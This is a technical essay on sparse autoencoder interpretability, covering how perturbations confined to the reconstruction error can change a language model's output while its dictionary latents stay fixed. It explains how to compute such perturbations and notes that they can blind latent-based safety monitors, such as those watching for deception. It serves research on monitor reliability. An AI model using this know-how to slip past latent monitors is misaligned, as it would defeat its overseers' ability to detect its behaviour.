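# Perturbations that change a model's output while its sparse dictionary latents stay the same

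## Sparse dictionaries, reconstruction error and what "unchanged latents" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal states of a larger one in a form people can read. The larger network is usually a language model, which takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. Image models do the same with patches of a picture. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, an activation has 3,584 numbers, and hardly any of them means much alone. The SAE turns this vector into a short list of active entries from a much larger dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents, and people can often name one by reading the passages that activate it.

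The reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct, and its contents are unlabeled. Later layers still receive the full activation, including this error. So in principle, a change to the input or to the activation itself could alter the model's behavior without changing the latents. A change that keeps the latents the same, exactly or within a stated tolerance, is a latent-preserving perturbation. If such perturbations can change the output, someone who reads only the latents has an incomplete account of the model, and a safety monitor that runs on latents can miss changes in the model's behavior.

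In the better-known failure, the latents give roughly a false alarm instead of missing a change. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing one token of a prompt cut the overlap between its old and new active latents to roughly 20–30%, while simple classifiers on the model's own activations still recognised the prompt's topic or sentiment about as often as before.

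### Code, reconstruction and error

Write $x$ for the activation. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, lightly adapted, an SAE computes

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(\pi(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and the reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat{x}$.

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, called its encoder direction. The latent's pre-activation $\pi_i$ is the dot product of that row with $x$, plus a constant. The firing rule $\sigma$ then sets nearly all the pre-activations to zero, which gives the code $z$, with one value per latent. The decoder matrix has one column per latent, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by the latent's value, plus a fixed vector.

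Since $e = x - \hat{x}$, the equation $x = \hat{x} + e$ holds exactly for every activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this to insert an SAE into a running model without changing the model's outputs. It computes $e$ on the original input, holds it fixed and adds it to the decoder's output. Diagrams that trace a model's computation through latents usually show $e$ as a separate error node, which has no interpretation.

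The same identity pins down where a latent-preserving perturbation acts. If $x$ and $x'$ have the same code, they have the same reconstruction, so

$$x' - x = e' - e.$$

All of the change sits in the error. Whatever the output does in response, it does because of a part of the activation that the latents do not describe. (How much the model's ordinary behaviour depends on $e$ is a separate, empirical matter.)

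### Firing rules and the price of a short list

Most dictionaries use one of three firing rules:

- ReLU: $z_i = \max(0, \pi_i)$. A latent fires whenever its score is above zero.
- JumpReLU: $z_i = \pi_i$ if $\pi_i > \theta_i$, and $0$ otherwise. Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta_i$, which training sets.
- TopK: the $k$ largest scores keep their values and all others become zero.

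Suppose four latents have scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. ReLU gives the code (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0). JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 gives (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0), and TopK with $k = 1$ gives (3.0, 0, 0, 0). Each rule would give the same code if the fourth score were −50 instead of −0.5, which is one way an activation can change while its code stays fixed.

TopK sets its cut-off at the $k$-th largest score, so a latent can drop out of the code because another latent's score rose, even if its own score stayed the same. This matters for any claim about unchanged latents. Bussmann et al. (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule by applying the limit to a whole batch of samples at once, which lets the number of active latents differ from one sample to the next.

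Thresholds above zero are useful because a latent's score is often slightly positive when the thing it responds to is absent. ReLU keeps these false positives in the code. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that lowering the constant $b_{\text{enc}}$ would remove them but would also shrink every genuine value. A separate threshold sets the weak scores to zero without changing the strong ones.

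Training minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and $S$ punishes long lists. ReLU dictionaries usually take $S$ to be the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty), which has the side effect of pushing all values down. JumpReLU dictionaries use the number of active latents, L0. TopK needs no penalty, because $k$ fixes the length of the list directly.

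For a given training method and dictionary size, a shorter list normally means a worse reconstruction. The dictionaries in *Jumping Ahead* have about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, some 37 times the length of the activation, and on average fewer than 100 of them fire on a token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. They note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the length of the activation vector. But a list that long defeats the purpose of a sparse dictionary. Usable dictionaries therefore normally have some error, so a nonzero $e$ is only a weak objection to one.

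### What it would take for the latents to be the whole story

Take a set $S$ of inputs, and let $f(s)$ be the model's output on input $s$ and $z(s)$ its code. The latents are complete on $S$ if there is some function $g$, of the code alone, such that

$$f(s) = g(z(s)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } S.$$

The idea predates SAEs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed it in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) for classifiers explained with a set of concepts. They required the concept scores to be a sufficient statistic for the prediction, meaning that once you have the scores, nothing else about the input helps you predict the output. This is a much stronger requirement than relevance. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a popular earlier test could only show that a concept was related to a prediction, and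 might find several mildly related concepts but miss the critical one.

Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example of this. A model takes $m$ independent coin flips as input and outputs 1 if the number of heads is odd. The first $m-1$ flips alone predict the output no better than chance. Their completeness score runs from 0 for random guessing to 1 for matching the model's accuracy, so a set of $m-1$ correct concepts out of $m$ scores 0.

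In the example, two inputs that agree on the first $m-1$ flips and differ on the last have the same code but different outputs, so no function $g$ of the code, however complicated, can give the correct output for both. For any dictionary, one pair of inputs in $S$ with identical codes and different outputs refutes completeness on $S$. Such a pair does not refute completeness on a smaller set that excludes one of the two inputs, and it does not show how common such pairs are. Much of the disagreement about latent-preserving perturbations is about which $S$ matters.

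The absence of such pairs is weak evidence of completeness, because codes are long lists of real numbers and two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same one. On a finite collection of ordinary text, a lookup table from codes to outputs would therefore satisfy the definition without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each point in activation space its own latent, with no structure at all. One sensible response is to limit $g$, as Yeh and colleagues did by fitting a small two-layer network that maps concept scores back to an activation and then running the model's remaining layers on it. Another is to search deliberately for pairs with matching codes, using latent-preserving perturbations.

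### Why good scores do not settle it

Researchers mostly grade dictionaries on three numbers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. The other two involve the model's behaviour. The experimenter replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the middle of a run, thereby deleting the error, and looks at the predictions. KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities $Q$ for the next token $t$ are from the original ones $P$, as $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, which is zero only if the two are identical. Loss recovered uses cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the actual next token:

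$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for its benchmark. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero.

Loss recovered has the most obvious flaw. Its baseline is zeroing the activation, which damages a language model so badly that almost anything else looks good. With made-up but plausible losses of 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros, the score is 98%. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent dictionary scores 98.2% on GPT-4, yet the resulting loss is what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

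FVU has a different problem, which is that it weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the model may care about quite different directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how lopsided this can be. In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70–99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, largely because of huge values at a few token positions that depend little on the text. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

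$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

A dictionary that reconstructs the dominant direction well can reconstruct everything else badly and still score almost as well. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance overall but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Among public dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the headline figure in Google's Gemma Scope 2 and nearly 99 times in Qwen Scope. The gap in Qwen Scope almost disappears after dropping the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme size, and the gap in the original Gemma Scope is negligible. This is a reason to check how someone computed an FVU, but not to distrust every FVU.

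KL divergence comes closest to a test of completeness. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ tests one particular $g$, which decodes the latents and then runs the rest of the model. If the KL were exactly zero on every input in $S$, that would prove completeness on $S$. But people report a small average. If one token in a thousand had a KL of 10, a total change of prediction, and the rest had zero, the average would be 0.01. The average is also taken over text much like the training text, which a deliberately constructed perturbation need not resemble.

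Poor scores don't rule out completeness either. Suppose the L1 penalty has shrunk all the latent values by a tenth. The reconstruction is then too short and the KL gets worse, but the code might still determine the output through a $g$ that scales the values back up. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve of reconstruction quality against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging a dictionary, but strictly speaking, a good curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for completeness in the sense above.

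### Three things "unchanged" can mean

In the strictest sense, "unchanged latents" means that the same latents fire with the same values. Only this sense gives a clean refutation and guarantees that the entire change lies in the reconstruction error.

A looser claim is that the same latents stay active and their values drift a little. Some of the effect may then pass through the reconstruction. If 60 active latents with decoder directions of length 1 each drift by 0.1, the reconstruction moves by about 0.8 when those directions are at right angles, and by as much as 6 when they all line up. To attribute the output change to the error, an experimenter has to decode both codes and check how much of the change the two reconstructions produce on their own. Such a perturbation refutes the claim that a small drift in the code can only mean a small change in output, which is arguably the claim people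 who monitor latents depend on. It doesn't refute exact completeness, because the codes differ. Some measures ignore values altogether. Li and colleagues, for instance, compare the sets of most active latents, so two codes could match perfectly on their measure and still have quite different values.

In the weakest sense, "unchanged latents" means that only a chosen subset stays fixed, such as the dozen that a monitor watches for signs of deception. The other latents can change, so the perturbation may affect the output entirely through them, with no contribution from the reconstruction error. This is a problem for the monitor, but it isn't evidence that the full dictionary is incomplete. SAEBench uses "completeness" in a different sense, for whether a small set of latents captures all of a single concept.

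Any of these claims also needs to specify a layer and a set of token positions. Later layers move information between tokens, so changes in the codes at other tokens can change the output even if the code at the last token stays fixed. For a dictionary on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its result), the clean test holds the code fixed at every position of one layer, since the activations at those positions together determine everything that follows. A dictionary on a single component's output covers less, because information also flows around the component. A change that appears only in the reconstruction error at layer 9 may show up as different latents at layer 20, where someone reading both layers would catch it.

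Token position also affects the scores. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, discard the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan report that in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out only the first token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

### Changing the input or changing the activation

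An input perturbation changes the tokens or pixels, and the network then runs as usual. An activation perturbation keeps the input fixed and adds a vector to $x$ at a chosen layer and position, and the remaining layers run on the result.

Editing the activation gives the experimenter far more control than changing the input, because they can pick any direction and size and aim for an exactly identical code. But perhaps no input would ever produce the edited activation. A matching pair found this way refutes completeness on a set that includes such artificial states, and may imply nothing about text. Input changes avoid this objection, and Li and colleagues argue that they are also the more realistic threat, since an attacker can type a prompt much more easily than edit a model's internals.

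Token swaps are a coarse way to perturb a model, because changing one token alters the activation at its own position and potentially at every later one. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini replace a single word with a synonym, without adversarial intent, the overlap in active latents fell by about 30%. Most word swaps therefore probably can't keep the code identical across a whole layer, and experiments on real text will tend to allow a tolerance or hold only a subset of latents fixed. Images allow finer control because experimenters can change pixels by tiny amounts.

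## How an activation can change while every latent stays fixed

A short list of latent values cannot determine a vector of a few thousand numbers, so many activations produce the same latent values. An experimenter can calculate from the dictionary's weights which changes to an activation leave those values fixed, but has to run the model to find out whether the rest of it responds to those changes.

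### The reconstruction-swap test

Let $d = x' - x$ be the change to the activation at one layer. As the previous section showed, an unchanged code means an unchanged reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so the error becomes $e' = e + d$. If the experimenter replaces either $x$ or $x'$ with its reconstruction, the remaining layers receive the same $\hat{x}$. The two runs are then identical from that layer on, and any effect of $d$ on the output disappears.

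If the codes match exactly, the reconstructions $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}'$ are identical, so swapping them in for the activations $x$ and $x'$ always removes the perturbation's effect, and the test only checks for bugs. The test is informative when the codes match approximately. If $F$ is the rest of the model, the perturbation's effect is $F(x') - F(x)$, and the part that remains after the swap is $F(\hat{x}') - F(\hat{x})$. If almost none of the effect remains, the small change in the latents probably doesn't explain it.

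Even if the swap cancels the effect, I would say only that the error probably carries it, because the swap also deletes the error that was there before the perturbation. That can damage the model so that it responds less to everything. Setting the activation to zero in both runs would also cancel the effect, but it would show little about the cause. Two mixed runs help here. One feeds the model $\hat{x} + e'$, the old reconstruction with the new error, and the other feeds it $\hat{x}' + e$. If $\hat{x} + e'$ reproduces the effect and $\hat{x}' + e$ does not, the error carries it. The two partial effects need not add up to the full one, since the later layers are nonlinear.

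Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, split a perturbation in much the same way. With $E$ for the encoder, $D$ for the decoder and $h$ for the starting activation, the part of a perturbation $\delta$ that the reconstruction misses is

$$\delta_{\text{res}} = \delta - \big(D(E(h+\delta)) - D(E(h))\big).$$

They add each part back separately and look at the model's behaviour. They warn against comparing the lengths of the parts instead, because decoder directions are not at right angles, so the lengths don't divide up the perturbation in any meaningful way.

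The swap cuts the whole path only if it replaces the residual stream at every token position. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes this stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. But information can flow around any single attention or MLP block (the two components of a layer), so an effect that survives a swap at the block's output may not involve the block's latents.

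### Which changes leave the code alone

An active latent $i$ with encoder direction $w_i$ has the value $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. Adding $d$ to the activation $x$ makes it $w_i \cdot x + w_i \cdot d + b_i$, so the value stays the same only if $w_i \cdot d = 0$.

An inactive latent $j$ has more freedom. Its value is zero before the change and remains zero as long as its score does not pass the threshold $\theta_j$. The room it has is its slack, $s_j = \theta_j - \pi_j(x)$, so the condition is $w_j \cdot d \le s_j$. It can fall as far as it likes. The allowed set at $x$ is everything that meets both conditions:

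$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \{\, d : \; w_i \cdot d = 0 \text{ for active } i, \quad w_j \cdot d \le s_j \text{ for inactive } j \,\}.$$

Each equality removes at most one dimension, so with $n$ numbers in the activation and $k$ active latents, at least $n - k$ dimensions remain. More remain if some of the active latents' encoder directions are linear combinations of others. If every inactive latent has some slack, the inequalities remove no dimensions, because a small enough step in any remaining direction satisfies all of them.

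Gemma 2 2B, one of the three models Balogh (2026) studied in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, has activations of 2,304 numbers. The densest dictionaries that Bussmann et al. trained on its residual stream use 64 latents per token, which leaves at least $2{,}304 - 64 = 2{,}240$ free dimensions, about 97% of the space. Their sparsest dictionaries use 16 latents, which leaves at least 2,288.

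This count doesn't depend on how well the dictionary was trained. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same number by dividing activation space into regions, one for each set of latents that can be active together. It shows that within a region the dictionary is a single affine map (a matrix plus a constant) whose rank is the number of active latents. With 64 active latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the map's output is constant along the other 2,240. Latent values can vary within a region, so the allowed set is only the slice of the region where those values are also fixed.

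They also show that the regions are convex, and the allowed set is convex for the same reason. If $d$ is allowed, so is every shorter step in the same direction. An experimenter can therefore scale a perturbation up from zero to $d$ and measure how the output changes while the code stays constant.

How far the scaling can go depends on slack. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the first inactive latent fires just beyond

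$$t_{\max} = \min_{j:\, w_j \cdot u > 0} \frac{s_j}{w_j \cdot u}.$$

Many latents could set this limit. The Gemma dictionaries of Bussmann et al. have 16,384 latents, so about 16,320 inequalities constrain 2,240 free dimensions. If the encoder directions were random, that many inequalities would almost certainly bound the set in every direction. If the encoder directions also all had length 1 and the same slack $s$, an activation could move roughly $12s$ in a random free direction before another latent fired, but only $s$ along one latent's encoder direction. Real encoder directions are not random and real slacks vary a lot, so I'd only trust this as a reason to expect the set to be large in most directions and narrow in some.

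Having 2,240 free dimensions doesn't guarantee that any of them affect the model's output. Let $v$ be the gradient of some output score with respect to the activation. A small step $d$ changes the score by $v \cdot d$ to first order. Since $d$ is orthogonal to every active latent's encoder direction, only the component of $v$ orthogonal to their span contributes. If $v$ lies entirely inside that span, the change is zero. The gradient is very unlikely to lie exactly inside a particular 64-dimensional subspace of a 2,304-dimensional space, but the component outside it could be small, and the geometry doesn't determine how small.

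Finding the most effective direction is then straightforward. Cui and colleagues collect the encoder directions they want to hold into the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiply each gradient by

$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{\dagger}A^\top,$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse. This removes everything along those directions and leaves the rest. They take repeated steps this way, cap the total length, and measure afterwards whether the held latents moved. They hold only the latents that an intervention targets, so their allowed set is much larger than $\mathcal{A}(x)$. To keep the full code, $A$ would need every active latent, and each step would also have to stop at the nearest inactive latent's threshold.

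### A worked example with three latents

Suppose the activation is $(2, 0, 0.2)$ and the dictionary has three latents. Each latent's score is a different coordinate of the activation, each threshold is 1, and the decoder writes each latent's value back to the same coordinate.

Only the first latent fires. The code and the reconstruction are both $(2, 0, 0)$, and the error is $(0, 0, 0.2)$. The second latent has slack 1 and the third has slack 0.8, so the allowed changes are those with $d_1 = 0$, $d_2 \le 1$ and $d_3 \le 0.8$.

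Adding $(0, 0, 0.7)$ changes the activation to $(2, 0, 0.9)$. The third score is now 0.9, and no new latent fires. Suppose a later layer computes $4x_3 - x_1$ and acts on whether the result is positive. The result is $0.8 - 2 = -1.2$ before the change and $3.6 - 2 = 1.6$ after it. The decision flips while the code stays at $(2, 0, 0)$, so no function of the code can give the right decision in both cases.

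The swap test gives $-2$ for both activations, because the later layer receives $(2, 0, 0)$ each time. The swap therefore removes the effect of 2.8. It also changes the original output from $-1.2$ to $-2$, because it deletes the original activation's reconstruction error.

If we instead add $(0.1, 0, 0.7)$, the first latent changes slightly and the code becomes $(2.1, 0, 0)$. The later score rises from $-1.2$ to $1.5$, a change of 2.7. The score computed from the reconstruction falls from $-2$ to $-2.1$, so the change in the first latent contributes $-0.1$ and the change in reconstruction error contributes the other $+2.8$. The two contributions add up to the total here because the later computation is linear.

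Lowering the third latent's threshold to 0.5 reduces its slack to 0.3. While that latent is silent, $x_3$ can then reach at most 0.5, and the later score at most $4 \times 0.5 - 2 = 0$. The score cannot become positive unless the latent fires, so someone watching the latents would get a warning before the decision flips.

This protection depends on the first coordinate being 2. At an activation of $(1.5, 0, 0.2)$, the later score can rise to 0.5 with the same dictionary while the third latent stays inactive. Even at $(2, 0, 0.2)$, the score can move from $-1.2$ to 0 with no change in the code. The latents are therefore still incomplete if the score's value matters, rather than just its sign.

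The dictionary in this example has a latent for exactly the right direction, but a value of 0.9 is below that latent's threshold, so the code omits it. The later layer then multiplies the value by 4. If the dictionary had no latent for the third axis, $x_3$ could take any value without changing the code, and lowering thresholds would not help.

### How the firing rule changes the room

The four scores from the previous section (3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5) show what each firing rule does to the allowed set.

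| Firing rule | Scores that cannot change | Slack of the other latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 3.0 | 1.8, 2.6, 3.5 |

For a fixed encoder, JumpReLU allows every change to the activation that ReLU allows, and usually many more. A positive threshold gives the score of each already silent latent extra room to rise, equal to the threshold, before the latent turns on. Weakly positive scores, which had to stay exactly the same under ReLU, now only have to stay at or below the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the threshold to screen out these weak scores as false positives. If later layers ignore them, screening them out does no harm. If later layers use them, as in the example above, a perturbation can change the output through them while every latent stays fixed.

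Training can lower a ReLU latent's constant until its score is well below zero whenever the latent's concept is absent. The score then has room to rise without activating the latent, so trained ReLU dictionaries aren't necessarily safer.

TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so whether a latent is active depends on the others, while under ReLU each latent's activity is independent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls ReLU's rule absolute and TopK's relative. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the set of activations on which a single TopK latent fires as a union of hyperpyramids, whereas the set for a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a half-space.

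If every latent must stay exactly fixed, the active values can't change, so the smallest of them acts as a common threshold for every inactive latent. The allowed set has the same form as before, with slack $s_j = \pi_{(k)} - \pi_j$, where $\pi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest score. Unlike the JumpReLU thresholds, this one depends on the activation being perturbed. When the smallest active score is barely above the inactive scores, there is hardly any room to perturb the activation.

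TopK and JumpReLU differ more when "unchanged" means only that the same latents stay active, even if their values change. Raising all scores by the same amount never changes which latents are active under TopK, but a large enough increase would activate every latent under JumpReLU. An unchanged set of active latents is therefore weaker evidence of a small change in the activation when the dictionary uses TopK.

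When a BatchTopK dictionary is being trained, which latents are active for one token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so there is no fixed allowed set. At inference, Bussmann et al. replace the batch rule with one global threshold, estimated from the smallest positive latent values across several batches. The trained dictionary then behaves like a JumpReLU dictionary with the same threshold for every latent.

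Comparing dictionaries by their thresholds alone can be misleading. In a comparison in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the BatchTopK threshold is much higher than the JumpReLU thresholds and falls as the number of active latents rises, as expected, since a lower threshold lets more latents fire. The JumpReLU thresholds rise instead. The paper's tentative explanation is that the encoder constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ also increase, and the thresholds rise to offset them. Slack accounts for this, because raising a latent's threshold and its constant by the same amount leaves $\theta_j - w_j \cdot x - b_j$ unchanged.

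Adding a latent to a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, without changing the existing ones, adds one condition to the allowed set. The condition is an equality if the new latent fires at $x$ and an inequality if it doesn't, and neither can make the set bigger. Lowering a latent's threshold has a similar effect. It reduces that latent's slack by the same amount at every activation where the latent is inactive, and once the slack runs out, the latent fires and its value must stay fixed.

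This result offers limited reassurance for two reasons. First, people usually train a new, larger dictionary instead of adding latents to an old one. Its encoder directions and thresholds are all different, so the result doesn't show that the larger dictionary's allowed set lies inside the smaller one's. Second, inequalities can shrink the set but not reduce its dimension. Under TopK with $k$ fixed, a dictionary of a million latents leaves at least $n - k$ free dimensions, the same lower bound as for a dictionary of a thousand. Removing all of them would take as many active latents as the activation has entries.

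Some dictionaries also process the activation before encoding it. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of the activation's own coordinates and then rescale the result to length 1, so the conditions above apply to the rescaled vector. Adding the same number to every coordinate of the original activation leaves the code unchanged, and so does multiplying the centred vector by any positive factor. If the experimenter reverses both steps before putting the reconstruction back into the model, the reconstruction is computed with the new average and length. It then changes even though the code does not, and the identity $e' = e + d$ fails unless the average and length count as part of the code.

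### From activations to inputs

Everything so far assumes that the experimenter can add $d$ directly to the activation. Producing $d$ by changing the input is harder, because the experimenter then controls $d$ only through the layers before the dictionary.

Start with inputs that can vary continuously, such as pixels. Write the input as a long vector $s$, and let $J_p$ be the Jacobian of the activation at position $p$, meaning the matrix of derivatives of each of its numbers with respect to each input number. A small input change $\epsilon$ moves that activation by roughly $J_p\,\epsilon$. Substituting into the earlier conditions gives

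$$w_i \cdot J_p\,\epsilon = 0 \text{ for active } i, \qquad w_j \cdot J_p\,\epsilon \le s_{j,p} \text{ for inactive } j, \qquad \text{at every position } p.$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the model cuts it into 196 patches and 64 latents fire on each, keeping those latents fixed imposes 12,544 equalities, which leaves at least 137,984 directions free in pixel space. Many of those will be useless for changing the output, because they barely move the activations at this layer or because the movement has little effect on later layers.

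The conditions also hold only to first order when the experimenter perturbs the pixels, because the network between the pixels and the dictionary is not linear. When the experimenter edits the activation itself, the scores are exactly linear in $d$, so an equality that holds for a small step also holds for a large one. With pixels, a direction that leaves the latents unchanged for a tiny step will start to change them for a bigger one. The experimenter therefore has to take short steps, recompute the Jacobian along the way, and correct or report any drift that builds up.

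Text makes this harder, even before considering that tokens are discrete. If a token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input) could vary continuously, changing one embedding of 2,304 numbers could affect the activations at that token and every later one, and each position adds 64 equalities. After 36 positions there are $36 \times 64 = 2{,}304$ equalities, as many as there are numbers to adjust, so a free direction is no longer guaranteed. Activations far from the changed token may hardly respond to it, in which case allowing a small tolerance helps a great deal. Changing several embeddings at once also helps. Still, keeping every later code exactly fixed is a serious constraint on a long passage.

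Real tokens can't vary continuously. An experimenter can only replace one token with another, and the nearest alternative may be far away in embedding space. No small $\epsilon$ is available, so the first-order condition is at best useful for ranking candidate replacements before running the model on them. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, but, as noted earlier, two different texts will almost never produce exactly the same code.

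Experiments on text therefore have to say how close is close enough. Balogh's example is a clinical system that must distinguish "3 doses" from "8 doses". For an original and a changed text he measures the relative movement of the code,

$$D = \frac{\|z' - z\|}{\|z\| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. He separates the pairs with $D = 0$ from the pairs with $D$ below some margin $\gamma$, and argues that exact equality is too brittle a criterion for codes made of floating-point numbers. I think that's right, but a margin admits cases that the strict argument excludes. If a code has length 50 and one silent latent starts to fire at 2, then $D$ is 0.04, and a margin of 0.05 counts the pair as unchanged. Balogh also reads the code at the last token only, which leaves the other positions free to carry the difference. For pairs found in this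 way, the reconstruction swap is what separates a change that went through the error from one that went through a small movement of the latents, and experiments on real inputs have used it for this.

An edit that leaves the code fixed at one layer may still change the latents of dictionaries at later layers, so holding those latents fixed adds further conditions. Cui and colleagues treat all the latents they want to hold, at any layer, as one function of the perturbation. At each step, they compute the Jacobian of that function and remove from the gradient every direction that would change a held latent to first order. This holds the latents only approximately, and when they used it to restore behaviour that an intervention on chosen latents had suppressed, the held latents still drifted by about 13% on average.

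Lieberum and colleagues released residual-stream dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Suppose someone edits the last token's activation after layer 12, counting from zero, and wants to keep the latents fixed there and at every later layer. If 64 latents are active in each of these 14 dictionaries, the edit must satisfy 896 equalities. To first order, that leaves at least 1,408 of the activation's 2,304 dimensions free. This count covers only the prediction of the next token, and each further token the model generates adds its own conditions.

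If such a perturbation changes the next token, it must also change the activation after the final layer, because the model computes its prediction from that activation. The code is fixed at all 14 layers, so by the identity at the start of this section, any change in a layer's activation must be a change in its reconstruction error.

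## The case that dictionaries leave out computation that matters

If a change in the reconstruction error can change a model's next token, a dictionary may be leaving out part of what the model computes. Cui and colleagues hold a version of this view. They argue that clamping the right latents (fixing them at a chosen value) can stop a behaviour without removing the model's ability to produce it. The argument is strongest in a form that covers near matches between codes as well as exact ones:

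1. If the latents fix the model's output over some set of states, then any two states in the set with the same code give the same output.
2. There are pairs of states whose codes are the same, or nearly the same, and whose outputs fall on opposite sides of a decision, such as which of two names comes next.
3. Where the two codes differ slightly, the slight difference isn't what flips the decision. Feeding the model only the resulting change in the reconstruction leaves the decision as it was.
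4. Both states belong to the set over which people use the dictionary to explain the behaviour.
5. So the latents do not fix the output over that set, and what they omit is enough to change the decision.

Step 1 restates the definition of completeness. Steps 2 and 3 are empirical. Step 3 is needed because step 2 includes the word "nearly", and the mixed runs described in the previous section can test step 3. Sceptics dispute step 4 when an optimiser has built one of the two states, and the next section covers that dispute.

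### Influence and necessary routes

Researchers usually show that latents matter by changing them and observing the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes one such experiment on an in-context learning task, in which a model works out what to do from its prompt. The researchers zeroed nine latents they had selected for the task, then added the original reconstruction error back. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead zeroed sets of nine other latents with similar firing rates and strengths, accuracy averaged 93.6%.

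The nine latents clearly influence the task, and on most prompts the unmodified error couldn't do the task without them. But this doesn't show that the task has to pass through them. Cui and colleagues call a set of latents a "causal handle" if intervening on it changes the behaviour. They reserve "complete intervention bottleneck" for a set the behaviour must pass through, meaning that once the set is clamped, no admissible change to the activation restores the behaviour.

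People often confuse these two ideas, partly because of the vocabulary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that zeroing latents tied to single tokens lowered those tokens' scores in all eight combinations of model and dictionary tested. The paper calls this necessity, but in Cui and colleagues' terms it shows a handle.

The distinction is older than sparse dictionaries. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, imagined a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one works. An account that includes only one circuit reproduces the model's answers perfectly and misses half of the computation. To catch this, they required an account to keep matching the model as parts of both are removed. If $M$ is the model, $C$ the account and $F$ the average performance, then

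$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every subset $K$ of $C$. In the example, let $K$ be the one circuit in the account. The account is then empty and fails, while the model carries on with the other circuit. (Wang and colleagues call this criterion completeness, but it concerns which components an account includes, not whether latents fix the output.)

They applied the test to a real task, indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averages 3.56. Three attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, do most of the copying of the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked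 out all three, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead.

After adding these backup heads to their account, they looked for sets $K$ that would expose remaining gaps. Randomly chosen sets and whole classes of heads revealed only small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads one at a time to maximise the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Optimised tests are therefore worth running, because an account can look complete under a few arbitrary knockouts even when a deliberate search would expose large gaps.

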